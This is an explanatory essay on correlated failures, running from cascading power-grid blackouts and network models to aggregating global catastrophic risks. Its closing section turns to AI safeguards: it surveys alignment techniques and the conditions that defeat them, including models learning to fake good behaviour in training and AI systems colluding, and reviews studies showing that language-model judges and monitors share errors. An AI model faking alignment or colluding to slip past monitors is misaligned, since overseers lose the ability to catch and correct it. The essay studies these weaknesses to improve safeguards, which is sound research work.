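The panel summarised the causes in a "root cause tree", but the central mechanism is a loop in which high voltage disconnects generators and the loss of generators raises the voltage. Analysts who build an ordinary fault tree have to cut such loops. They could still have included a box for "high voltage disconnects many generators" if they had thought of it. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically feasible, so recognising the danger was probably harder than removing it would have been.

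### How far one failure spreads

The simplest model of a cascade leaves out the physics. Suppose each failure causes $m$ further failures on average, each of those causes $m$ more, and so on. If $m$ is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - m}.$$

If each failure causes $m$ further failures on average, a cascade that starts with one failure averages 2 failures in total when $m$ is 0.5, 10 when $m$ is 0.9 and 100 when $m$ is 0.99. Raising $m$ by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore makes the average cascade ten times as large. If $m$ is above 1, a single failure can keep spreading until the network has no parts left to fail.

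This is called a branching model. It describes interdependence using independent draws, since each failure causes a random number of further failures, regardless of how many the others cause.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, fitted such a model to ten years of records from a North American utility. They treated failures less than an hour apart as one cascade, and split each cascade into steps wherever more than a minute passed between failures. Over all steps, $m$ averaged 0.29, but it rose from 0.18 at the first step to about 0.75 after the fourth. A model with $m$ fixed at 0.29 would therefore greatly underestimate long cascades. It predicts that the 6,254 initial failures would lead to about 18 failures at the fifth step or later, whereas the utility recorded 651.

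The rise could mean that each failure weakens the grid and makes the next more likely, but it could also come from a hidden variable such as weather. Suppose $m$ is always 0.8 for the one initial failure in ten that happens in a bad storm, and always 0.1 for the rest. Cascades in good weather soon die out, so the later steps come almost entirely from storms and the average $m$ rises towards 0.8.

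| Step | $m$ in the utility's records | $m$ in the storm example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The pattern is similar, although no failure in the example weakens the grid. Dobson and Carreras used only the times of failures, not their causes, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. Keeping more spare capacity on the lines would help if failures weaken the grid, but sturdier towers might do more if storms cause the failures.

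Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) tested independence more directly in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*. They grouped 10,942 automatic line failures from 14 years into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first step. When they gave the same failures random times, the average $m$ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the clustering was not due to chance. Nobody has a comparable record for cascades between global catastrophes.

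The data also show that the next failure was on the same line about 23% of the time, on a neighbouring line about 17% of the time, and further away in the remaining 60% of cases. In half of all cases, it was more than 100 miles away. A model in which failures spread only between neighbours, like a disease, would miss most of this spread.

A branching model may also understate the danger if it follows only one kind of failure. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found that counting line failures and lost demand together showed the system to be closer to the point where cascades grow out of control than counting either alone did.

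### The sizes of real blackouts

Large cascades are rare, but much more common than they would be if lines failed independently. Dobson and Carreras found that the number of lines lost roughly follows a power law, in which the probability of losing $n$ lines is proportional to $n^{-2.8}$. Losing 100 lines is therefore about 630 times less likely than losing 10. If each extra line instead halved the probability, losing 100 would be about $10^{27}$ times less likely. The record contains too few very large cascades to show how far the power law continues.

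The number of lines lost is only a rough guide to harm, since most cascades interrupt no one's supply. But in 2004 Carreras and colleagues reported a similar pattern in fifteen years of North American blackouts, using measures such as lost power and customers affected. A few extreme events can therefore account for much of the total harm.

One proposed explanation is that grids keep returning to the edge of large cascades because growing demand uses up spare capacity and companies add capacity after a blackout. This remains a conjecture, and the predicted sizes depend on details of the models. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) compares models that remove overloaded lines one at a time with those that remove all overloaded parts at once. The one-at-a-time models give approximate power laws, while the others mostly produce either small blackouts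 or very large ones.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations rely on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a 2009 preprint published in *Nature* in 2010, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied how this mutual dependence affects two networks.

In their model, the two networks have the same number of nodes, and each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. If some power stations fail, their partners in the communication network fail too. This cuts other communication nodes off from the main cluster, so they fail, and so do the power stations that depend on them. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

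Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, $k$ the average number of links per node, and $P$ the share still working at the end. In a single large network with random links,

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP}),$$

because a working node must have survived and have at least one link to the working cluster. With two networks, it needs such a link in both:

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2.$$

The square appears because the model draws the links of the two networks independently. The table gives results for an average of four links per node.

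| Nodes that survive the initial damage | Still working in a single network | Still working in paired networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes and keeps a working cluster until 75% of them are gone, whereas a pair of interdependent networks collapses abruptly after losing about 39%. Networks with a few highly connected hubs withstand random damage well on their own. In pairs, they are more fragile than networks with evenly spread links, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

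The mathematics is sound, but its relevance to real grids depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that any node cut off from the main cluster stops working, although part of a grid can sometimes keep running alone if it has enough generators. The second is that a node fails as soon as its partner does, although control equipment usually has backup batteries.

### The right links and the wrong physics

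Some engineers had already criticised models based only on the pattern of links. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures and attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared two link-based measures with the blackout sizes given by a model that calculated power flows.

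All three measures showed that well-chosen attacks did more damage than random failures, but they disagreed about which attacks were worst. The better of the two link-based measures, which counts how many generators each node can still reach, had a correlation of only 0.48 with blackout size. Many failures that barely affected this measure caused very large blackouts. In the power-flow model, removing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. An earlier paper had attracted government and press attention by arguing that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be especially damaging, and a utility that relied on it might have protected the wrong substations.

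Korkali and colleagues applied the same criticism to interdependence. They paired the Polish grid with a communication network, disabled 5% of the nodes at random, and varied how many nodes were linked across the two networks. In a model like Buldyrev's, more coupling always made collapse more likely. They then used a power-flow model in which the communication network let a control centre detect overloaded lines and cut supply or demand to relieve them.

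| How failures pass between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Communication equipment always has backup power | Fewer large blackouts |
| Communication equipment becomes more likely to fail as the local power loss grows | Fewer large blackouts, but with less benefit |
| Generators and customers also disconnect as soon as local communications fail | More large blackouts |

Coupling helped in the first two cases because the control centre could stop a cascade. Buldyrev's model includes the communication links but not the control they make possible. Korkali and colleagues consider the third case unrealistic, since engineers design grids to avoid it. Valdez and colleagues cite Italy's 2003 blackout as an example of power and communication failures making each other worse. Korkali and colleagues dispute this common reading, saying that communication failures reportedly slowed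 the recovery, which made the blackout longer but not more widespread.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found, in another model, that a moderate number of connections between two networks made the largest cascades rarer but small ones more common.

Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev, accept that their simple models show what could happen but do not precisely predict how particular systems will behave. They argue that detailed engineering models have so many parameters that it is hard to see why a cascade occurs. This is a reasonable defence of the 2010 model as a way of discovering a mechanism, but it does not justify advising a utility to keep its power and communication networks apart.

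The engineers' models have gaps too. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that full simulations of alternating current are the most accurate but often take too long for large grids and many scenarios. Hines and colleagues therefore used a linear approximation, as did Korkali and colleagues. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), an earlier version of Korkali and colleagues' paper, explains that the approximation holds every voltage at its normal level and sets reactive power to zero, which it calls "not a particularly good assumption". The approximation is useful for studying overloaded lines. But because it fixes the voltages, a model of the Spanish grid that used it could not have reproduced the 2025 blackout, even if it had included every line and generator.

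## Can global catastrophic risks be listed and added up?

There is no record of civilisation-ending catastrophes comparable to the records utilities keep of line failures, so estimates of how likely such catastrophes are rely heavily on judgement. In the best-known attempt, *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each hazard on a list would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

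| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |

Asteroids and exploding stars are also on the list, but are too unlikely to affect the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an online commentary, quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

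The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 17.8% if they were independent, 10% if the less likely ones could happen only when the most likely one did, and 19% if no two could happen together. Ord's total is one in six, or 16.7%. Assumptions about correlation therefore change the total by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Correlation matters more when choosing what to work on. Eliminating engineered pandemics would lower the total by 2.8 percentage points if the risks are independent, but not at all if such a pandemic could happen only alongside an AI catastrophe. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be somewhat positively correlated. He suggests starting from independence, then checking whether a decision would change under the two extreme assumptions about correlation.

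He also describes risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one directly. He measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. He roughly estimates that without war between great powers, the total would fall by a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is about seventeen times his figure for nuclear war in the table, because a great-power war could also lead to dangerous weapons programmes or a reckless race to build AI. Risk factors are another way of dividing up the same total, so adding them to the list would count some of the risk twice.

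Ord explained in an online comment that, for several hazards including nuclear war, he assumed the collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that civilisation would recover nine times out of ten. Collapse without recovery is then about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubled his estimates. He did not include a hazard's effect on other risks, such as what governments might do on the brink of a nuclear war. Ord therefore does not ignore interaction, but the figures in his list leave much of it out.

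### When one catastrophe is survivable and two are not

Suppose that two catastrophes, A and B, each have a 10% chance of happening this century.

| How A and B are related | At least one happens | Both happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Always happen together | 10% | 10% |
| Never happen together | 20% | 0% |
| A raises B's chance from 10% to 30% | 19% | 3% |

In the last row, B still has a 10% chance if A does not happen. The chance of avoiding both is therefore 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the same as under independence. But the chance of both triples, from 0.1 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.3. (B's overall chance rises to 12%.)

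If either catastrophe alone would end civilisation, the middle column gives the existential risk, and A's influence on B doesn't change it. If civilisation could survive either one but not both, the last column gives the existential risk, and A's influence triples it. In the second case, an analyst who asked only whether each catastrophe could end civilisation by itself would report no existential risk. In fault-tree terms, {A, B} is a minimal cut set, and the analyst has looked only for cut sets with one member.

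Timing matters too, because civilisation might recover from the first catastrophe before the second. Suppose two catastrophes are fatal only if they happen within ten years of each other. If they are independent and equally likely at any time in the century, the chance of a fatal pair is 0.19%. If A can trigger B soon afterwards, as in the last row, B is more likely to happen and more likely to happen close to A, so the chance is about 2.2%, more than eleven times as high.

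With enough hazards, coincidence alone becomes a serious danger. Ten independent catastrophes like these would have about a 7% chance of producing at least two within ten years of each other. Ord argues that a single catastrophe is more likely than several at once, which is also true here, since the chance of exactly one in the century is 39%. But if a single catastrophe were fatal one time in a hundred and a close pair one time in five, the pairs would account for most of the existential risk.

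### How catastrophes might combine

Cremer and Kemp share Futerman's view that a hazard is only one part of a risk. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could have worldwide effects if it happened where important shipping lanes or undersea cables meet. They also mention the sudden warming that would follow if a war or an eruption stopped solar geoengineering for a long time.

These examples show how hazards could combine, but not how likely or harmful the combinations are. Futerman's example of a nuclear war during geoengineering suggests that a plausible story about two hazards does not always show whether the combination is worse than either alone.

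Cremer and Kemp reject Ord's division between risks and risk factors because they think nobody understands society well enough to draw it. They would instead ask how much a process raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, given the state of the world. This is a better question than whether a hazard could kill everyone, but it is very close to Ord's definition of a risk factor. They also object, correctly, that nobody can check the accuracy of Ord's numbers, but nobody could check an answer to their own question either.

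Luke Kemp and colleagues applied similar reasoning to global warming in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They proposed that food shortages, water shortages and economic damage could reinforce one another until whole societies failed. Warming could also help trigger other disasters, such as wars, and make it harder to recover from them. Their most concrete evidence comes from comparing maps of extreme heat and political fragility. In a scenario with high emissions and a growing population, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, and some of these places are in politically fragile countries. The overlap shows who would be exposed, but not how much the heat would raise the chance that a government falls or that its fall affects other countries. The paper mainly sets out a research agenda and does not estimate the probability of a global catastrophe.

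David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposes a mechanism that does not require any particular hazard. He suggests that if technology keeps developing, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to destroy them is almost certain. In his simplest model, a system needs all of its $N$ components, and component $i$ fails with probability $F_i$, independently of the others. The system then fails with probability

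$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - F_i).$$

Manheim compares an old family farm, which depended on a few things such as draft animals and a blacksmith, with a modern one that needs satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If each input has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a farm with three inputs has a 3% chance of failing, and one with a hundred inputs has a 63% chance. If every input had an equally reliable, independent backup, the second farm's chance of failing would drop to 1%. Complexity therefore makes a system fragile when its parts lack substitutes.

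Manheim argues that substitutes will disappear because efficiency is profitable and resilience is not. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, even if its failure does much greater damage to others, so it spends too little on preventing failure. People also discard old equipment and forget old methods, which makes it hard to return to them. Moderate spending on safety could make matters worse, because companies would have time to build more complex systems between failures if failures were rarer.

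Manheim offers evidence that hidden dependencies exist. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had closed. One study of companies in several industries found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers shared a supplier further up the chain. But the carmakers could keep building cars by offering fewer colours, so the case also shows that people can adapt when something fails. Manheim acknowledges that his argument needs several other conditions, including failures that spread or happen together. He also acknowledges that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. Even if a collapse is almost certain eventually, it may be very unlikely this century.

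Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, combine many of these ideas in one framework. They define a global catastrophe roughly as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and distinguish four sources of risk:

- hazards, such as a new disease
- vulnerabilities, such as reliance on a few staple crops
- amplification, as when countries respond to high food prices by restricting exports, which raises prices further
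- latent risk, which becomes active only in certain circumstances, as when survivors of a collapse cannot rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone

They argue that vulnerability has grown because the world has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. For instance, the number of air passengers rose from two billion a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019, which helps diseases spread. They accept that connections also protect people from small shocks, and illustrate the trade-off with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

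Suppose that each of 100 loose ladders has a 1% chance of falling, and that the ladders, if tied, have a 0.1% chance of all falling together. Tying them reduces the average number of falls from 1 to 0.1, but raises the chance of losing them all from almost zero to 0.1%. Whether to tie them therefore depends on whether one is more worried about average losses or about losing everything. The framework does not include such probabilities for air travel, food or trade, so it cannot show whether connecting those systems has been worth the risk.

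Arnscheidt and colleagues also give the example of the Ever Given, a ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. This small accident had a large effect, but it was very far from a global catastrophe. They say their framework is not a complete causal model and can hide the role of particular people and companies. It also starts from hazards that occur with some probability, which they admit does not suit slow or tangled causes well.

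### A simulation of several catastrophes at once

Undheim and Ahmad tried to put numbers on such combinations in their 2024 paper, *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*. They wrote five scenarios for the years to 2075, involving runaway AI, a climate disaster, escaped synthetic organisms, a world war, and an economic boom followed by collapse. They estimated how each would affect 19 indicators, including economic output, trade, population and biodiversity.

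The world generally recovered within about 25 years when the disasters happened separately, but not when several happened close together around the middle of the period. Undheim and Ahmad conclude that two or more catastrophes could put humanity on a path towards extinction.

This result comes largely from the assumptions. In most of the single-disaster scenarios, the indicators grow more slowly but do not shrink. In the combined scenarios, Undheim and Ahmad assume negative growth rates and little recovery, and in the worst case they increase the damage by up to a further 30%. The change from positive to negative growth accounts for the difference between recovery and decline. For example, if economic output normally grows by 3.5% a year and a disaster halves this rate, output is still 54% higher after 25 years. If output instead shrinks by 1.75% a year, it is 36% lower.

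The number of disasters needed also varies within the paper. It is three to five in the summary, which assumes a modest interaction, and five to seven in the discussion if two disasters do only twice the damage of one. The model does not include deaths caused by the disasters, and Undheim and Ahmad say that even their worst scenario does not reach extinction. The model usefully illustrates how much depends on interaction, but it provides no evidence about how strongly real catastrophes interact.

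### Ord, Halstead and Futerman

In the discussion under *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Ord said that the truth is always more complex than any model, and that extra complexity is worth adding only if it improves accuracy enough to justify making the model harder to use and explain. He prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only to correct an obvious fault, and he is happy to wait for supporters of complex models to produce important results.

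This is a sensible rule when events can expose a model's faults. It worked for reactors, where analysts learned from experience to include the link between a loss of power and leaking pump seals. But an analyst who reports no risk from A or B alone may see no fault in the model until both have happened. The results Ord asks for in this field must therefore be discoveries that people can check beforehand, such as Boyd and Wilson's finding about New Zealand's dependence on imported fuel.

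John Halstead, who has written a long report on climate change and existential risk, repeatedly asked Futerman how climate change would cause a catastrophe. He said attempts to add up its effects usually find that it makes the economy 1% to 5% smaller than it would otherwise be, which would still leave people richer on average than today. He cited a 2019 study that put the loss at about 5% in 2100 even with roughly 5°C of warming, and said warming now looks likely to be between 2°C and 4°C.

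Futerman replied that such models work best in conditions close to the present and reveal little about extremes. A simple calculation supports him. If there is a 99.9% chance of losing 5% of output and a 0.1% chance of losing everything, the average loss is about 5.1%, so an estimate of the average could be accurate and still leave out Ord's entire one-in-1,000 risk. However, Halstead also relied on studies of separate effects, such as damage to farming and rising seas, none of which comes close to causing collapse. Only something much stronger than moderate interactions, such as a chain of failures that continued after the original shock, would turn a 5% loss into a total one, and it is reasonable to ask how such a chain would work.

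Halstead also argued that, by Futerman's reasoning, the misuse of antibiotics, bad monetary policy and many other problems could cause disastrous cascades, just as climate change could. If so, he argued, civilisation should hardly have survived this long. He asked why droughts and storms had not set off global cascades in the 1920s or in 1980, when the world was poorer.

Futerman answered that a cascade with a 5% chance of happening in a century would probably not have happened yet. He is right, since the chance of getting through any forty years without one would be about 98%. Even fifty years without a global cascade would rule out only rates above about 6% a year, with 95% confidence. Halstead's argument is evidence against the view that ordinary disasters often bring down civilisation, but it is only weak evidence against rare cascades.

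Futerman attributes much of the disagreement to different standards of proof. He thinks that ruling out an existential risk takes more evidence than saying that something could plausibly contribute to one. This is true partly because the second claim is much weaker. "Climate change could contribute" is compatible with a risk of one in a million. But the claim that climate change adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the total risk and the claim that it adds less should meet the same standard. His rule is a good reason not to dismiss a danger too quickly, but it applies to almost every danger, so it gives no reason to rank climate change above the others.

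### Can the critics' approach rank priorities?

Halstead asked why cascades would change the order of the main risks, since AI and biological weapons could also cause cascades. If interactions doubled every risk, the order would stay the same. It changes only if some hazards interact more strongly than others, and analysts can use ordinary probability to show how much more strongly.

Suppose again that there are ten possible catastrophes, each with a 10% chance of happening this century and each survivable alone, but that any two together are fatal. If catastrophe A happens, the chance of each of the other nine rises to 30%. The others have no effect on one another.

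| Measure taken | Chance of a fatal combination |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Prevent A | 23% |
| Prevent one of the other nine | 26% |
| Make half of the fatal combinations survivable | 15% |

Preventing A does about twice as much good as preventing any of the other catastrophes, although an analyst who looked at each one alone would rank them equally. Measures that help people survive many combinations, such as food stocks, could do more good than preventing any one catastrophe. The critics therefore have a strong case for looking beyond a list of hazards.

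They have not provided the figures needed to do this for real hazards. Manheim says he has no answer to how likely or important the different ways of failing are. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend looking for places where a small intervention could greatly reduce the risk, but say there is still no synthesis across the main sources of risk. The storylines that Futerman favours could help people notice that A makes other catastrophes more likely, but someone would still have to judge whether A raises their chances to 11% or 30%.

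When Halstead pressed him, Futerman reluctantly estimated that climate change adds anywhere from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to existential risk. The low end would rank climate change below supervolcanoes on Ord's list, and the high end would be twenty times his figure for nuclear war.

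## Do AI systems and their safeguards fail independently?

AI developers increasingly use several safeguards together, an approach engineers call defence in depth, because no single safeguard is reliable enough. This works only if the safeguards do not all fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but a tenth of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

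Even a modest shared cause brings the risk much closer to the second figure. In the beta-factor model used earlier for pumps, if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, then all ten safeguards fail together about once in a hundred times, which is a hundred million times as often as if they failed independently.

### Seven techniques and their weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend:

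- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
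- Representation engineering: researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, then trains new helpers on the combined results.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then considered which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

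| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
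| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

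Five of the seven conditions could each cause human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training to fail. These three techniques are also the cheapest, because they fit the way companies already train language models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses, but they would cost more or produce less capable systems. A company under competitive pressure is therefore likely to choose safeguards that share weaknesses.

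Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition could defeat both. But how often two techniques fail together depends on how likely their shared weaknesses are, not just on how many they share. If that last condition has a 30% chance of holding and would defeat both techniques, both fail at least 30% of the time. Two techniques that share five weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of occurring, would fail together because of them at most 5% of the time.

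Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned from published research and did not test any combinations. Some of their judgements are uncertain. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but say in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail for different reasons.

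### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many safeguards use one language model to check another. It is easier to measure how often models make the same mistakes than how often whole alignment techniques fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

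When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is worrying for anyone who expects better models to be better at checking one another. However, some agreement would occur if one wrong answer was more plausible than the others. The figures also measure how often wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong on the same question.

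Those models are now old, but recent ones also make mistakes together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors.

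At an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, whereas an independent model with the same accuracy would catch 92%. On another set of questions, from a safety dataset, the three models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

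*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although the correlation averaged 0.90 among a group of weaker models. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, but even the top of that range is well below 0.56. The correlation depends on the models and tasks, so a developer would need to test the models it plans to combine on the work they will do.

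### Ten copies, 1.4 forecasters

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy because independent errors tend to cancel. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this benefit remains when the forecasters are language models. The study tested small models on questions about common misconceptions instead of real future events. Across four models, the errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. At that level, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

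To see why, suppose that each of $N$ forecasters has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their total error is the sum of $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)r\big).$$

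The average of $M$ independent forecasts would have variance $\sigma^2/M$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

$$M = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4.$$

Adding more copies barely helps, because $M$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.5 here. When Begin and colleagues ran simulated betting markets with 5 to 40 copies of one model, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. A single copy alone scored 70%.

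The same formula applies to models that judge answers or estimate quantities. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates.

| Study | What it combined | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
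| Begin and colleagues | 10 forecasters using different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Using different models helps, but not nearly as much as their number suggests. A larger effective number does not guarantee better decisions either. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

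In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) real forecasting questions about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

These correlations exaggerate how alike the models' mistakes are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening, and each model forecasts 50% plus an independent random mistake of about 10 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each model's error, and the model's own mistake contributes 0.01. The correlation between two models' errors is then 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their mistakes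 are independent.

Spiro's three models shared some avoidable mistakes. They all overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Human forecasters on the same website had about half the models' average squared error, although they could follow the news while a question was open.

Researchers also dispute the cause of the correlation. Begin and colleagues attribute it to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes models favour answers people prefer. In one family of small models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a different form of preference optimisation, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They trained the models only very briefly and compared different models instead of copies of one, so the two results may not conflict.

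### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, and allowed for this with a standard model from educational testing. In that model, the probability that AI model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

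where $\theta_j$ is the AI model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the question is, and $a_i$ measures how strongly ability affects the result. $\Phi$ is the same bell-curve function as in the mortgage example. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured the correlation that remained. It was much smaller than earlier estimates, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

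A second experiment showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no correlation remained, although those models probably have similar designs and training data. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

Suppose every model in a study misses the same 10 questions out of 100. The researchers will classify those 10 as hard and have nothing left to explain. If they then add models that answer most of the 10 correctly, the questions no longer look hard, and the original models turn out to share a blind spot. Shared blind spots are therefore difficult to detect when a study includes only similar models.

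On the more varied leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found that models clustered more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects. They take this as evidence of some real similarity beyond what difficulty explains. On the other leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models being tested. Kohli used sentence-comparison questions, each answered by 100 people, and treated disagreement among the people as a sign of difficulty. If the nine AI judges had been independent, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Difficulty explained about 7% of that gap, or 14% when measured more finely. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be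 wrong on fewer than one. However, a judge was counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of the people, and some of the questions are ambiguous.

Hossain and colleagues used weaker models to measure question difficulty. Controlling for difficulty left the average correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset, at 0.47, and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Both studies suggest that ordinary difficulty does not fully explain why models tend to fail on the same questions. Neither is conclusive, because a question can be hard for every leading model without being hard for people or weaker models.

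### Why the joint failure rate matters whatever its source

If a dangerous request gets past both a model and its monitor, the harm is the same whether they share a blind spot or the request was hard to recognise. Eckhardt and Lee showed that ordinary programs can fail independently on each input and still fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates, because some inputs are harder than others. An engineer who adjusts the correlation for difficulty and then multiplies the average failure rates will therefore underestimate the risk.

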